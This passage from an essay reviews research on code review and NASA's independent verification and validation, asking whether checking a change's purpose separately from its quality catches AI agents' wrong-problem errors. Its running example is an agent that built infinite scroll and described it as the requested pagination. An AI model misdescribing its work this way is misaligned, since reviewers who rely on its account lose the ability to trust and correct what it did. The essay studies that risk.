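Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something in plain view because your attention is on something else. Drew, Võ and Wolfe demonstrated it in experts in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013). They asked 24 radiologists to search chest scans for lung nodules, which are small growths that can be cancerous. The researchers inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last set of scans. Twenty of the radiologists did not see it. Eye tracking showed that most of those who missed it had looked straight at it.

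If the same thing happens in code review, a reviewer hunting for bugs could read every line of the infinite scroll and never notice that there are no pages. Neither the size of the error nor the reviewer's experience would help. So far this is an inference from radiology, and the analogy is imperfect. Gorillas had nothing to do with the radiologists' task, but code reviewers are supposed to check that a change does what somebody wanted. The comparison works only to the extent that reviewers have, in practice, narrowed their task to finding faults in the code. The counts from Microsoft and elsewhere are compatible with that, but can't confirm it because they don't include what reviewers missed.

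Radiologists who find one abnormality are less likely to find another, an effect known as satisfaction of search. In *Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology* (1990), Berbaum and colleagues took chest X-rays that showed a real abnormality and added an artificial nodule to some. Radiologists were worse at detecting the original abnormality when the nodule was there. Similarly, a code reviewer who has found a real bug, or five badly named variables, might feel they have done their job and miss that the change solves the wrong problem.

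This is the only one of the three that the code review studies come close to testing. In the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, finding one defect made no detectable difference to finding the other. Of the 52 people who found the discount error, 26 also found the missing "break", compared with 24 of the 54 who had not found the discount error. Fregnan and colleagues also describe an experiment by Spadini and colleagues in which seeing an existing comment about one bug did not lead reviewers to overlook bugs of other types.

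Neither result rules out the effect. Careful reviewers tend to find more of everything, which could hide some interference between the two defects. Berbaum and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the same X-ray with and without the extra nodule, and a proper test in code review would need a similar comparison. It would also have to test whether reviewers miss a wrong-problem error, because both planted defects in the Java experiment were ordinary faults. Still, these experiments don't support the claim that small bugs distract reviewers from big misunderstandings.

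The halo effect concerns judgment more than noticing. Edward Thorndike described it in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (1920), after seeing that army officers' ratings of their men's physique, intelligence, leadership and character were far too closely correlated. An officer who thought well of a soldier apparently thought well of everything about him. But good qualities might really go together in some people, so an experiment provides better evidence. For *The Halo Effect* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson showed students one of two filmed interviews with the same lecturer, who spoke English with a foreign accent and was warm in one film and cold in the other. Students who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold version found them irritating. They generally denied that their liking for him had affected these ratings.

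Applied to code, the halo effect would make a tidy change with clear names and plenty of tests seem more likely to be the right change. That would produce misses. It would also produce false alarms, because a reviewer might conclude from messy code that the author had misunderstood the task when they hadn't. None of the code review studies here tested either prediction. A direct test would give some reviewers the infinite scroll in clean code and others the same infinite scroll in clumsy code, then count how many in each group noticed that it was not what the developer wanted. (Whether AI judges show a halo effect is a separate matter, and researchers have tested that more directly.)

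When a human wrote the code, its quality is some evidence that they understood the request, because a developer who chooses variable names carefully has probably read the request carefully too. It is less clear that this holds for agents. In the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, complaints about faulty code fell as a share of all complaints over 14 months, while the share about misread intent showed no clear trend. If agents' code is improving faster than their understanding of requests, reviewers who learned to trust clean code by working with human colleagues will trust it too much when it comes from agents.

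### Reviewers who begin with the purpose

Skilled reviewers may not lose sight of a change's purpose among the other things they have to check, although everything above assumes that reviewers do. In *Code Review Comprehension*, Wurzel Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues (2025) watched ten experienced reviewers carry out 25 reviews from their own queues and asked them to think aloud. They found that in 23 reviews, the reviewer gathered context about the change before inspecting it. In the other two, the reviewer already had plenty of context. Reviewers used the pull request's title and description in 21 reviews and the issue tracker, where teams record bugs and requests, in 11.

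They also use this information. One reviewer read that a change would add a counter for a certain kind of database loading, guessed how the author would have done it, and then checked the code against that guess. Another postponed a technical question about database tables because, at that stage, they were "checking mostly whether it makes sense". This looks much like checking intent first and quality second within a formally combined review. In the Java experiment, by contrast, participants reviewed an invented change that belonged to no project and that no colleague had asked for. Such laboratory studies could easily make reviewers seem less interested in purpose than they are at work.

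The observations show that a combined review can still consider purpose, but not how often such reviews catch changes that solve the wrong problem, because Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues did not measure detection. The reviewers also weren't typical. The researchers looked for people with long experience or a reputation as great reviewers, and at least one admitted to being more thorough than usual with somebody watching. Bacchelli and Bird, who approached Microsoft developers at random, saw more varied habits. Some developers read the description closely first, and some of their comments then asked the author to clarify the reasons for the change. Others went directly to a particular file, and file owners often felt no need to read the description.

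Even reviewers who begin with the purpose of a change have to learn it from someone. In one team that Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues observed, the reviewer and the author had agreed on the solution beforehand, so the reviewer had an independent idea of what the change should do. A reviewer who relies on the title and description has only the author's account. One participant approved a change with the remark "This is pretty much what I expected to see". That is a good reason to approve if the expectation came from the person who wanted the work, but when an agent has written the description, the expectation may come from the agent. In the pagination case, the agent described its infinite scroll as pagination, so a reviewer who started from that description would have found code that matched it.

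## Does telling reviewers what to look for help them find it?

Experienced reviewers often start from a change's purpose without prompting. A team could tell the others to check it, but this would help them catch changes that solve the wrong problem only if instructions affect what reviewers find. Researchers have tested this on requirements documents and code since the 1990s, and the results vary widely. In one experiment, asking reviewers to look for security faults raised the share who found a particular fault from 3% to 46%. Several trials of checklists and assigned roles found little or no gain. Nearly all the errors in these experiments were ordinary faults, so the results may not apply to checking intent.

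### Questions that make reviewers do the work

David Parnas and David Weiss proposed "active design reviews" in 1985. In the reviews they wanted to replace, a group received a long design document, looked for anything wrong with it, and met to discuss it. A reviewer could get through this by skimming, commenting on the wording, and keeping quiet about the rest. Parnas and Weiss wanted several smaller reviews instead, each covering one aspect of the design and done by people who knew about that aspect.

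They also changed the questions. A reviewer can answer "are the error conditions defined?" with a quick yes, so the designers would instead ask the reviewer to produce something, such as a list of what happens in each error condition or a short program that uses the design. A reviewer who has to use the document will get stuck if something is missing. On the memes page, "does this change add pagination?" is a passive question, because a reviewer could say yes after reading only the agent's description. An active question would be "how does a visitor get to page three?", which a reviewer couldn't answer if the page used an infinite scroll.

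Parnas and Weiss based their argument on reasoning and their experience with flight software rather than on a comparison with ordinary reviews. Their proposal also changes how much each reviewer covers, who the reviewers are, and what they have to produce, so even a successful trial of the whole proposal wouldn't show that the narrower task helped.

### Reading with a scenario or a role

Requirements documents are a good place to test whether telling reviewers what to look for helps, because a mistake there can lead developers to build the wrong thing, however well they build it. *Test-Driven Code Review* (Spadini, Palomba and colleagues, 2019) traces "scenario-based" reading to Porter and Votta, who gave inspectors more specific instructions than a typical checklist does. In an experiment that Porter, Votta and Victor Basili published in 1995, 48 graduate students worked in teams of three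 to inspect two requirements specifications. Some students had no particular method, some had a checklist, and some had scenarios. Each scenario directed a reader to one class of fault, such as inconsistent data types, incorrect functions, or functions that were missing or ambiguous.

The scenario teams found more faults than the other teams. Individual readers found more of the faults their scenario covered and no fewer of the rest, which is about as good a result as an advocate of separate intent checks could hope for. Students with a checklist did no better than students with no method.

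According to Spadini and colleagues, later experiments by Porter's group and by Miller and colleagues confirmed the result, while experiments by Fusaro and colleagues and by Sandahl and colleagues contradicted it without explaining when scenarios fail. One plausible reason for the conflicting results is that a scenario's usefulness depends on its questions, and somebody has to write suitable ones for each kind of document. But this is a guess, and it doesn't help a team predict which result its own reviewers would repeat.

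In 1996, Basili and colleagues tested a variant called perspective-based reading with professional developers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Each developer read as someone who would later depend on the document. Those reading as users worked out how they would use the system, those reading as designers sketched a design, and those reading as testers wrote test cases. The technique keeps Parnas and Weiss's idea that reviewers should produce something. Where the researchers found a clear difference, the developers did better with assigned roles than with their usual technique. The benefit was stronger on general documents than on documents from NASA's field, possibly because reviewers already know what to look for in familiar material.

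Reviewers are given different roles because each should then find different problems, so that together they cover more of the document. Regnell, Runeson and Thelin tested this assumption in 2000 with 30 graduate students, ten in each role. Students in different roles didn't differ significantly in how many defects they found, how quickly they found them, or which ones they found. Using a simulation, the researchers concluded that an experiment with 30 people could have detected fairly small differences. Their result undermines the idea that three reviewers in different roles catch more than three in the same role. It doesn't contradict the finding that reviewers with a role do better than reviewers without one, because the experiment only compared the roles with each other.

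The user's role is the closest of the three to intent validation, so it is discouraging that it didn't lead to different findings. This may be because a student playing the user has the same document as a student playing the tester, and knows nothing else about what real users want. If the document describes the wrong system, neither student can tell.

### Asking for one kind of fault

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tried a much simpler instruction. They recruited 150 people online, most of them software engineers with at least three years' professional experience, to review 160 lines of Java that let users register for a web service. The code had two planted security faults. If the database reported an error, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers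 can break.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group did an ordinary review. The other three knew that the researchers were interested in security faults, and two of them also had to work through a checklist. One checklist had 22 questions adapted from a widely used security guide, and the other had only the seven questions relevant to this change.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found the weak password protection |
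|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security faults | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Look for security faults, with a 22-question checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Look for security faults, with a tailored 7-question checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

(The paper prints the last figure as 61%, but its own count is 28 of 41, which is 68%.)

Braz and colleagues say that reviewers who focused on security were eight times more likely to find a fault, but this is a ratio of odds, like the figure from the file-order experiment. The share of reviewers who found at least one of the two faults was 24% in the ordinary review (8 of 33) and 72% in the other groups (84 of 117). That is three times as high, still a very large effect for a sentence or two of instructions. Participants could take as long as they liked, but the effect remained when the researchers adjusted for the time spent on each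 review, so extra time probably doesn't explain it.

Only one of the participants doing an ordinary review noticed the password in the log, and they worked at a bank that regularly warned its staff about this mistake. Nine of the others said they had been concentrating on something other than security, such as one who had been "optimizing for code structure/readability/architecture". People aren't always right about why they missed something, but these explanations fit the idea that reviewers narrow their task without noticing, and that an instruction can redirect them.

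Telling reviewers to look for security problems didn't always enable them to recognize one. Of the 41 people given the plain security instruction, 16 still missed the weak password protection, and the most common reason they gave was a lack of knowledge or experience. One participant with a checklist had considered MD5 during the review and decided it was a good choice.

Neither checklist was measurably better than the plain instruction. This is more surprising for the tailored one, because the researchers wrote it for this change and these two faults. Some participants read their checklist only after they had finished reviewing, and some ignored it. Earlier experiments had mixed results. Braz and colleagues cite one in which students with a checklist found more problems and raised half as many false alarms, and several in which a checklist made no significant difference.

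In a larger test of checklists, seventy developers at a software outsourcing company in India each reviewed one small code change and two large ones. They worked with no guidance, an 18-item checklist, or a "guided" checklist that led them through the code one class and method at a time. Most of them didn't normally review code. On average they found about 12% of the planted defects in the small change, 8% in one large change, and 2% in the other. The guided checklist seemed to help on the small change, and the ordinary one on the harder of the two large changes, but the developers found so few defects that neither result is strong. Those with the guided checklist also took about half an hour longer overall.

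The developers in India answered many basic questions about the code incorrectly, which probably explains more of the result than the checklists do. A list of where to look won't help reviewers find faults in a change they don't understand. A tool that dictates the order of a review could also hinder experts, since Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues describe the strategies of the experienced reviewers they observed as opportunistic.

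### What happens to the other faults

The security experiment can't show whether looking for security problems made reviewers miss other faults, because the researchers deliberately removed every other fault they could find from the code. If a reviewer has a fixed amount of attention, though, focusing on security should leave less for other faults.

Spadini, Palomba and colleagues tested this by studying the order in which reviewers read code. Programmers usually submit production code, which does the actual work, together with test code, which checks that it does. Reviewers tend to give the tests less attention. *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (2026) describes an earlier observational study which found that test files were no less prone to defects than production files but attracted less discussion. Some engineers recommend reading the tests first, partly because tests show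 how the author expects the code to behave. This can help a reviewer learn what a change is intended to do before seeing how it does it.

In the experiment, 92 developers reviewed one or two changes to JPacman, an open-source version of Pac-Man. One change had six planted errors and the other had eight. Some reviewers saw the tests first, some saw the production code first, and some saw only the production code. Those who had both could switch between them freely.

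| What reviewers saw | Bugs found in production code | Maintainability problems found in production code | Bugs found in tests | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests first | 28% | 8% | 40% | 7 min 11 s |
| Production code first | 33% | 21% | 17% | 6 min 27 s |
| Production code only | 28% | 18% | not shown | 5 min 29 s |

Reviewers who started with the tests found more than twice as many of the bugs in the tests, but missed more of the maintainability problems in the production code. Both differences were statistically significant, unlike those in production bugs found and time taken. Two outside raters, who didn't know which order each reviewer had used, saw no difference in comment quality. Starting with the tests seems to have shifted reviewers' attention from the production code to the tests more than it increased their attention overall.

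Reviewers who saw only production code did no better on it than those who started with the production code and also had tests to review. They spent about a minute less than that group, so they may have used the lighter task to finish sooner. A team that stops asking intent reviewers to check quality might likewise get a quicker review that catches no more problems.

One of the maintainability problems that Spadini and colleagues planted was a function that does more than it was supposed to. This is close to an intent problem, since it resembles an agent adding features nobody requested. Test-first reviewers missed maintainability problems more often, but the researchers don't report results for that single error, so we can't tell whether reading the tests first made it easier or harder to spot.

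Another experiment found less evidence of a trade-off. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, asked 85 developers to review code, and some of them could see an earlier reviewer's comment on it. In one version, the comment pointed out that the program would crash if it received an empty value as input, and the code contained a second bug of the same type. Of the 21 people who saw the comment, 13 (62%) found the second bug, compared with 2 of the 17 (12%) who didn't see it. Reviewers don't usually check for this kind of bug because they assume that whoever calls the code has already checked for empty values.

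The comment had no clear effect on whether reviewers found an unrelated bug that returned a wrong value. Fregnan and colleagues relied on this result when they doubted that one bug distracts reviewers from others, but the counts are less reassuring. Of the reviewers who saw the comment, 14 of 21 (67%) found the unrelated bug, compared with 14 of 17 (82%) of those who didn't see it. With groups this small, the difference could easily be chance, but the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 43 percentage points to a gain of about 11.

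The comment made no difference when it was about a type of bug that reviewers normally look for. Spadini and colleagues conclude that comments work by reminding people of things they would otherwise overlook. This fits the security experiment, where very few reviewers noticed the password in the log until somebody mentioned security. It also suggests why so many general checklists disappoint, since a competent reviewer would have checked much of what they list anyway.

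### Splitting the change instead of the question

A team can also narrow a review by giving the reviewer less code at a time. Programmers often bundle unrelated changes into one pull request, and agents that go beyond their instructions do it too. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2019), di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues asked 28 developers and students to review two changes to an arcade game. One improved an enemy's behaviour and the other reorganised existing code. Half the participants got both changes in a single pull request, and the other half got a separate pull request for each.

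The change contained three planted faults, all functional. The 14 reviewers who saw it as a single pull request found 20 of a possible 42 faults, and the 14 who saw it as two pull requests found 17. Participants chose how long to spend, and the median times were similar, at 14 and 13 minutes. Splitting the change didn't help reviewers find faults, and the slightly lower total for the split version could well be due to chance.

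Splitting the change into two pull requests may have reduced false alarms. Reviewers with the single pull request wrongly reported six faults, and those with two reported one. Di Biase and colleagues think that the smaller changes encouraged people to look at related files before objecting, and their screen recordings support this. The difference was statistically significant, but it was only five comments, and the researchers tested many outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests, so it would be unwise to expect a similar drop elsewhere.

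This experiment also has the only direct measure of whether reviewers understood what a change was for. Afterwards, participants answered questions about the change's purpose, such as whether it was meant to alter the enemy's behaviour, reorganise methods or change the game's display. Both groups answered well, with no detectable difference between them. But the questions covered what the change did, not whether anybody had wanted it. A reviewer could correctly say that a change adds infinite scroll without knowing that the developer had asked for pages.

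Splitting a change could help reviewers catch unrequested extras, though the experiment didn't measure this. If an agent puts the numbered pages in one pull request and a new caching layer in another, the reviewer has to accept or reject the caching layer separately, and is more likely to ask who wanted it. Some participants with the combined pull request asked for the two changes separately. Splitting can't help when an agent replaces the pages with infinite scroll, because that is a single change.

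### From finding faults to judging purpose

A prompt helped most when reviewers had been neglecting its target, so asking reviewers to check intent may help where they treat purpose, like the empty input value, as something somebody else has already settled. For example, a colleague who assumes that the requester and the agent agreed on infinite scroll won't question it until someone asks them to. Most of the reviewers whom Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues watched already began with the purpose, and reviewers like them would probably gain much less.

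Lack of knowledge is a more serious obstacle. A reviewer who doesn't know that MD5 is unsafe can look it up, and the answer is the same for every project, but they can't look up what the developer of the memes site meant by "paginate". An instruction to check intent could prompt a reviewer to ask, and this might be its main benefit. The code review experiments couldn't test this because the participants had no requester to ask.

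Wrong-problem errors also tend to look different from the faults in these experiments. Once a comment has pointed out one missing check for an empty value, a reviewer can search the code for others like it. An infinite scroll built in place of page buttons contains no suspicious line, so a reviewer has to know to expect the buttons. The closest match in the experiments is Porter, Votta and Basili's scenario for missing or ambiguous functions, where readers had to notice an absence. But those students were looking for gaps in a specification and had no finished program that they might mistake for complete work. Later experiments with scenarios also gave mixed results.

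Splitting a review also changes what the remaining reviewers feel responsible for. In the security experiment, three people in the ordinary review group said that finding the weak password protection wasn't their job. One assumed "there would be some separate security assessment". There was none, and the fault would have gone through. If a team appoints an intent reviewer, the quality reviewer may stop asking what a change is for, even when the intent reviewer is rushed or has misread the request. Giving every reviewer the same prompt carries less of that risk.

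A proper test of whether telling reviewers to check intent helps them would need human participants. Davila and Nunes (2021), in *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review*, examined 139 papers published up to 2019 and found that most evaluations of tools and techniques for reviewers had none. Researchers could give every reviewer the same request, background information and time, and ask some to review as usual, some to check the purpose first, and some to check only the purpose. The changes would have to include well-written solutions to the wrong problem, ordinary bugs in solutions to the right one, and sound work. The bugs would show whether reviewers who focused on purpose missed more of them. Sound work is needed because a reviewer who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

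## What did independent verification and validation achieve in engineering?

NASA has long assigned independent verification and validation (IV&V) teams, separate from the developers, to check its most critical software. These teams work on real projects with real requirements, unlike the participants in most code review experiments. They have found serious errors and seem to help most with misunderstood requirements, but in one NASA trial the software checked by an IV&V team cost far more and was no more reliable. The results are also weaker evidence for separating intent validation from quality verification than they first appear, because the same team usually does both.

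### What independence requires

The 1998 edition of the IEEE 1012 standard calls for three kinds of independence, which Arthur and Nance quote in *Verification and Validation Without Independence* (2000). Technical independence means that the checkers took no part in developing the software and must form their "own understanding of the problem". Managerial independence means that a separate organisation runs the checking, decides what to examine and how, and reports its findings without interference from the developers. Financial independence means that the developers don't control the budget for checking, so they can't stop an unwelcome analysis by spending the money elsewhere.

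Technical independence matters most for checking intent. A checker who learns from the developers what the software is for will inherit any misunderstanding they have, just as a reviewer who relies on an agent's description can mistake infinite scroll for pagination. Managerial and financial independence mainly protect checkers from pressure after they find a problem.

Few projects have all three kinds of independence. *Defect evolution in a product line environment* (Zelkowitz and Rus, 2004) describes a "classical" form of IV&V that has all three and a "modified" form that gives up some managerial independence. In the "internal" and "embedded" forms, the developer's own staff do the checking, which compromises all three. A coding tool that has a second copy of its model review the first copy's work is closest to these two forms.

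### How NASA's checkers work

NASA created its independent verification and validation programme after the Challenger accident in 1986. The company that developed the Space Shuttle's software had also been verifying and validating it, and in 1988 the National Research Council recommended giving the verification and validation to bodies outside the Shuttle programme. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Independent Verification and Validation Program* (2014), an audit of the programme's spending, recounts this history.

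Under NASA's software engineering requirement *SWE-141*, managers must arrange IV&V for projects in the agency's highest category, some in the next category, and any others that a senior official selects. The duty begins at Key Decision Point A, when a mission is still a concept. NASA's *Independent Verification and Validation Technical Framework* (2023) states that the aim is to ensure safety and reduce risk in software-intensive systems. Analysts ask whether the software will do what it should and avoid doing what it shouldn't, and how it will respond when conditions go wrong.

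The Shuttle is the best documented case. According to Zelkowitz and Rus, an outside contractor used the modified form of IV&V and worked alongside the developers. It first assessed the risks of each proposed change to the requirements. Later it read the new code and examined the developers' tests, though it rarely ran its own. Finally, it had to sign off that every critical issue had been dealt with.

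The contractor chose how deeply to examine each change. Even the lightest review covered the requirements, the risks, and the effect on the rest of the system, but not the code. A fuller review added the code, the developer's tests, the documentation, and a safety assessment. So when money was short, the Shuttle's checkers stopped reading the code before they stopped checking the requirements. The lightest review is close to an intent-only review, but Zelkowitz and Rus don't report what reviewers found at each level, so we can't tell how well it worked.

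The developer had to fix any serious problem the contractor found in the software, but less urgent changes went to a control board that could accept, reject or postpone them. The contractor had the most leverage at the end, because NASA's approval process for each flight included the contractor's certificate of flight readiness.

IV&V never covered everything. In 1992 NASA cut the number of Shuttle functions it covered from 15 to six. A year later the National Academies warned that deadlines and tight budgets can push managers to reduce IV&V when they should be expanding it. In 2014 NASA identified 17 projects that needed it and could pay for only 13. The Inspector General also found that a third of the programme's $37.5 million budget in 2013 went on buildings and administration. The audit examined NASA's spending and did not assess how many errors the checkers found.

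### Evidence in favour

A small experiment gives the most direct support for IV&V. *Evaluating the effectiveness of independent verification and validation* (Arthur, Gröner and colleagues, 1999) describes the experiment, a test of a US Army method funded by NASA's Langley Research Center. Two groups developed software from the same requirements, but only one had an IV&V team. The project's technical report, *Adding Value to the Software Development Process* (1998), reports that the group with the team found errors earlier, spent less time removing them, and produced a substantially more robust program. Arthur and Nance put the difference at one full development phase for finding errors and half the effort for repairing them. They add that the team caught ambiguities in the requirements and design documents that could have caused more errors later.

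But the experiment had only one group per condition, so differences between the groups' members could explain the result. The group with IV&V also had extra people looking for faults. The accounts differ on what the experiment compared. The technical report says that only one group had an IV&V team, while Arthur and Nance say that both groups did verification and validation but only one did it independently. Arthur took part in the study and is a strong advocate of IV&V, as the subtitle of the later paper, "A Recipe for Failure", shows.

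The Shuttle's record is much longer. Between 1988 and mid-1999, its IV&V contractor raised 777 issues, most of them minor, such as typing errors in documents or poor programming style. Zelkowitz and Rus looked more closely at the 164 most serious. Of these, 84 required no change to the software, usually because the documentation was unclear or the developer had to explain a test. The other 80 led to an actual or proposed change, and 13 of those could have endangered a mission if nobody had dealt with them.

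The developer found far more defects than the contractor did, logging 1,095 in the primary flight software alone across ten releases. The number of serious issues the contractor raised was 2–5% of the number of defects the developer found early, but 15% to almost 25% of the number it found late. Zelkowitz and Rus count this as evidence that the contractor found problems the developer had missed. However, about half of the contractor's serious issues turned out not to need a change, which weakens that evidence.

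Zelkowitz and Rus also compare flights before and after IV&V began. Before 1988, nine errors of the highest severity flew on Shuttle missions, three of them in code that didn't run. Over the next 11 years only one did, also in code that didn't run. IV&V probably contributed to the drop, but the software was also maturing. Each release changed only about 6% of the core code, and other improvements to the development process may have helped, as Zelkowitz and Rus acknowledge.

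Some individual cases are more useful for understanding intent. In mid-1999, two issues of the highest severity were still open, both about how the Shuttle's backup flight software handled an aborted mission. A different company had written the backup from requirements that didn't specify this behaviour, so it behaved differently from the primary software. That could have happened even if neither program had coding errors. In other cases the code used a correct algorithm that wasn't the one in the specification, and the teams agreed to keep it. A strict check against the specification would have rejected that code, even though it did what NASA needed.

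### A trial that found little benefit

NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory came to a much less favourable conclusion in the early 1980s. Page's *Methodology Evaluation* compared two projects that had an independent team with two earlier ones that didn't, all producing software for controlling satellites from the ground. The independent team worked for the same contractor as the developers but in a different part of the business, so it was less independent than IEEE describes. It checked the requirements and design, ran separate system tests, and reported its findings without fixing anything.

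Page had hoped the team would halve the share of errors that came from requirements. The team reduced it by 84–90%, and the projects had very few late surprises about what the software was supposed to do. Most of the other results were disappointing.

| Measure | Earlier projects | Projects with an independent team |
|---|---|---|
| Share of design errors that involved several components | 23% and 18% | 26% and 23% |
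| Share of all errors found after acceptance testing began | 18.2% and 23.0% | 15.6% and 17.5% |
| Effort to fix one of those late errors, relative to the average error | 2.78 and 2.76 | 2.88 and 2.76 |

Once in operation, both projects with an independent team had more errors per thousand lines than the average for this kind of software. Together they cost about 85% more than the two earlier projects. This comparison slightly overstates the extra cost, because the earlier projects seem to have been unusually cheap. Development on the newer projects took 2.2 staff-months per thousand lines, compared with an average of 1.7 across 12 similar projects. The independent team added another 16–18%, bringing the total to roughly 50% above average.

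Part of the extra cost came from friction between the developers and the IV&V team. The developers already had strained relations with several other groups, and the new team became one more adversary. Page had expected that dealing with the team would add about 10% to the developers' work, but their costs were about 30% above average, partly for other reasons. Page called the experiment "a management headache", but said the laboratory had made many mistakes in using the method for the first time. Page still expected IV&V to be worthwhile on larger projects and on flight software, where failures matter more. The laboratory's published account, *A practical experience with independent verification and validation*, concluded that IV&V had not helped the overall process or improved the product in these cases.

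Four projects are too few to establish how much IV&V costs or what it achieves. Still, the team's one clear success was in reducing misunderstandings about what to build, which suggests that a fresh reader can help with intent even while doing little for quality. But the measure covered only errors recorded from the start of coding, so it doesn't distinguish requirements errors the team caught earlier from those that never occurred.

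### What the savings estimates assume

Supporters of IV&V often argue that it pays for itself because errors cost more to fix the later they are found. Arthur and Nance cite a 1981 study by Radatz, which estimated that projects recovered 20–28% of the cost of IV&V if it started when coding began, and 92–180% if it started with the requirements. *A Case Study of IV&V Cost Effectiveness* (Neal, McCaugherty and colleagues, 1997) used the same idea to examine whether IV&V paid for itself on the Shuttle.

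Dabney, Barber and Ohi (2006) estimated the "direct" return, which counts savings on the project itself but not the value of avoiding the loss of a spacecraft. They used COCOMO II, a model that predicts software development costs. This return depends heavily on when the developers would otherwise have found each error and how much more the repair would have cost by then. When NASA's Program Analysis and Evaluation office reviewed the evidence in 2008, it found estimated returns ranging from 1.5 to 12 and no common method for calculating them.

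NASA's boldest claim depends heavily on these assumptions. Its IV&V facility reported saving $1.6 billion in 2006 on spending of $19 million, a return of 83 to 1. *Rocket science and big money*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reconstructs the calculation. NASA multiplied the 794 issues its checkers had found in requirements by 200, assuming that each would have cost 200 times as much to fix in operation. It applied smaller multipliers to issues from later phases, then divided the sum by the total number of issues, 2,239, to get 83.

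But 83 is only the average of the multipliers. It doesn't measure what the repairs would have cost in dollars, and it is based on the assumption that nobody else would have found any of these problems before launch. According to the essay, the same method would give less than 3 to 1 if the developers had caught each problem in the next phase. The essay also notes that several issues can have the same cause, so a single fix may resolve all of them.

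NASA's *ROI Example* uses a more cautious multiplier. In its hypothetical case, a bug costs $1,000 to fix during testing and $10,000 during operations, so each bug that independent testing catches in time saves $9,000. Page's measurements on the four satellite projects are consistent with a factor of about ten, since errors found in operation took 7 to 11 times as much effort to fix as those found during coding. However, the measurements don't show how much effort a mistake in the requirements would have taken to fix, and errors that survive until operation may simply be harder to fix. A reviewer may see an AI agent's pull request only minutes after the agent writes the code, so a saving that depends on catching errors months earlier could largely disappear.

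### Evidence since 2015

Recent evidence about NASA's programme is mostly indirect. In December 2019, a clock error kept Boeing's Starliner capsule from reaching the International Space Station on its first, uncrewed test flight. During the mission, engineers found a second software error that could have caused "catastrophic spacecraft failure" on the way home, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Safety Panel*. In response, NASA promised more audits of the flight software and said it would improve its own IV&V performance. This suggests that NASA's checking had fallen short, but it doesn't show whether the checkers missed the errors in the faulty code or never examined it.

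NASA (2026) describes a different kind of assessment, which used generative AI to collect every software-related hazard from a database covering several programmes. The same types of hazard appeared repeatedly in the Orion spacecraft, the Space Launch System and other projects. NASA sees this as a chance to improve its assurance work. The database lists things that could go wrong, and similar spacecraft will share many of them, so recurring hazards aren't evidence that IV&V failed. Comparing how often errors reached flight on similar projects with and without IV&V would be a better test.

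### Misunderstandings that people share

Other projects had requirements problems like those that Page and the Shuttle contractor found. In *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical, Embedded Systems* (1993), Robyn Lutz examined 387 software errors that testers had found late in the development of the Voyager and Galileo space probes. The errors that could endanger a spacecraft most often came from gaps between the written requirements and what the system needed, or from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the system. Among the safety-related errors where the software did the wrong thing or left something out, roughly six in ten on Voyager and eight in ten on Galileo came from a failure to understand the requirements.

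Many of these would count as wrong-problem errors, since better coding would not have prevented them. But Lutz studied errors that had survived until the teams put the system together and tested it. Earlier tests had probably removed many simple coding mistakes, making requirements look like a larger share of the problem. The result is better evidence of which serious errors survive ordinary testing than of how common each type is, though knowing which errors survive is arguably more useful for a second review.

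A separate team can still make the same mistake as the first. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Engineers sometimes build several versions of a critical program and use the majority answer, hoping that the versions' errors won't coincide. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities independently write a program for the same simplified missile-defence problem, then ran every version on a million test cases.

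Each program was quite reliable on its own, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the test cases, about ten times as often as their separate failure rates would predict if the failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. The students had not copied from each other, but some parts of the problem were harder than others, so different people tended to go wrong on the same inputs.

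The experiment tested programmers who all worked from the same specification, so applying its lesson to reviewers is an inference, though a fairly natural one. Two readers who see only the words "could we paginate?" may misread them in the same way even if they work for different organisations. AI models can share errors too, so a second model isn't automatically independent. IEEE requires checkers to form their own understanding but doesn't specify where it should come from. They may need to talk to the requester to catch a shared misreading.

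### A rule that requires both checks

Medical-device regulation separates verification from validation more clearly than NASA does. Since February 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration has required device makers to follow ISO 13485, an international standard for quality management. For most devices that pose more than a low risk, and some low-risk ones, manufacturers must carry out design verification, which checks the design against their own requirements, and design validation, which checks representative products against their intended use before release.

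Suppose the requirements for an infusion pump specify the size of the digits that show the dose. The pump could pass verification because the digits are the right size, then fail validation because nurses misread them on a dim ward. The manufacturer can't use verification as a substitute for validation, but it can have its own staff do both, and the rule doesn't require different people for each.

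The medical rule is almost the reverse of IV&V, which changes who does the checking but often leaves verification and validation together. The rule also doesn't separate intent from quality, because comparing a design with its requirements is already part of intent validation. It reflects what regulators consider necessary, but it isn't evidence about whether two separate checks catch more errors than one thorough check.

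### What IV&V leaves together

NASA's checkers generally handle intent and quality as parts of one job. The Shuttle contractor examined both requirements and code, and rated its findings on a single scale, from errors that could destroy the vehicle to badly named parameters. *The Role of Independent V&V in Upstream Software Development Processes* (Easterbrook, 1996) describes the same IV&V team checking both requirements and high-level design. In a tutorial for the research organisation MITRE, Florence notes that people often treat verification and validation as one activity.

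In both the Langley experiment and Page's satellite projects, adding a team changed who did the checking, how many people were involved, and how early they started. Neither study tested separate outside specialists for intent and quality on the same total budget, so the results of either study can't be attributed to splitting the review.

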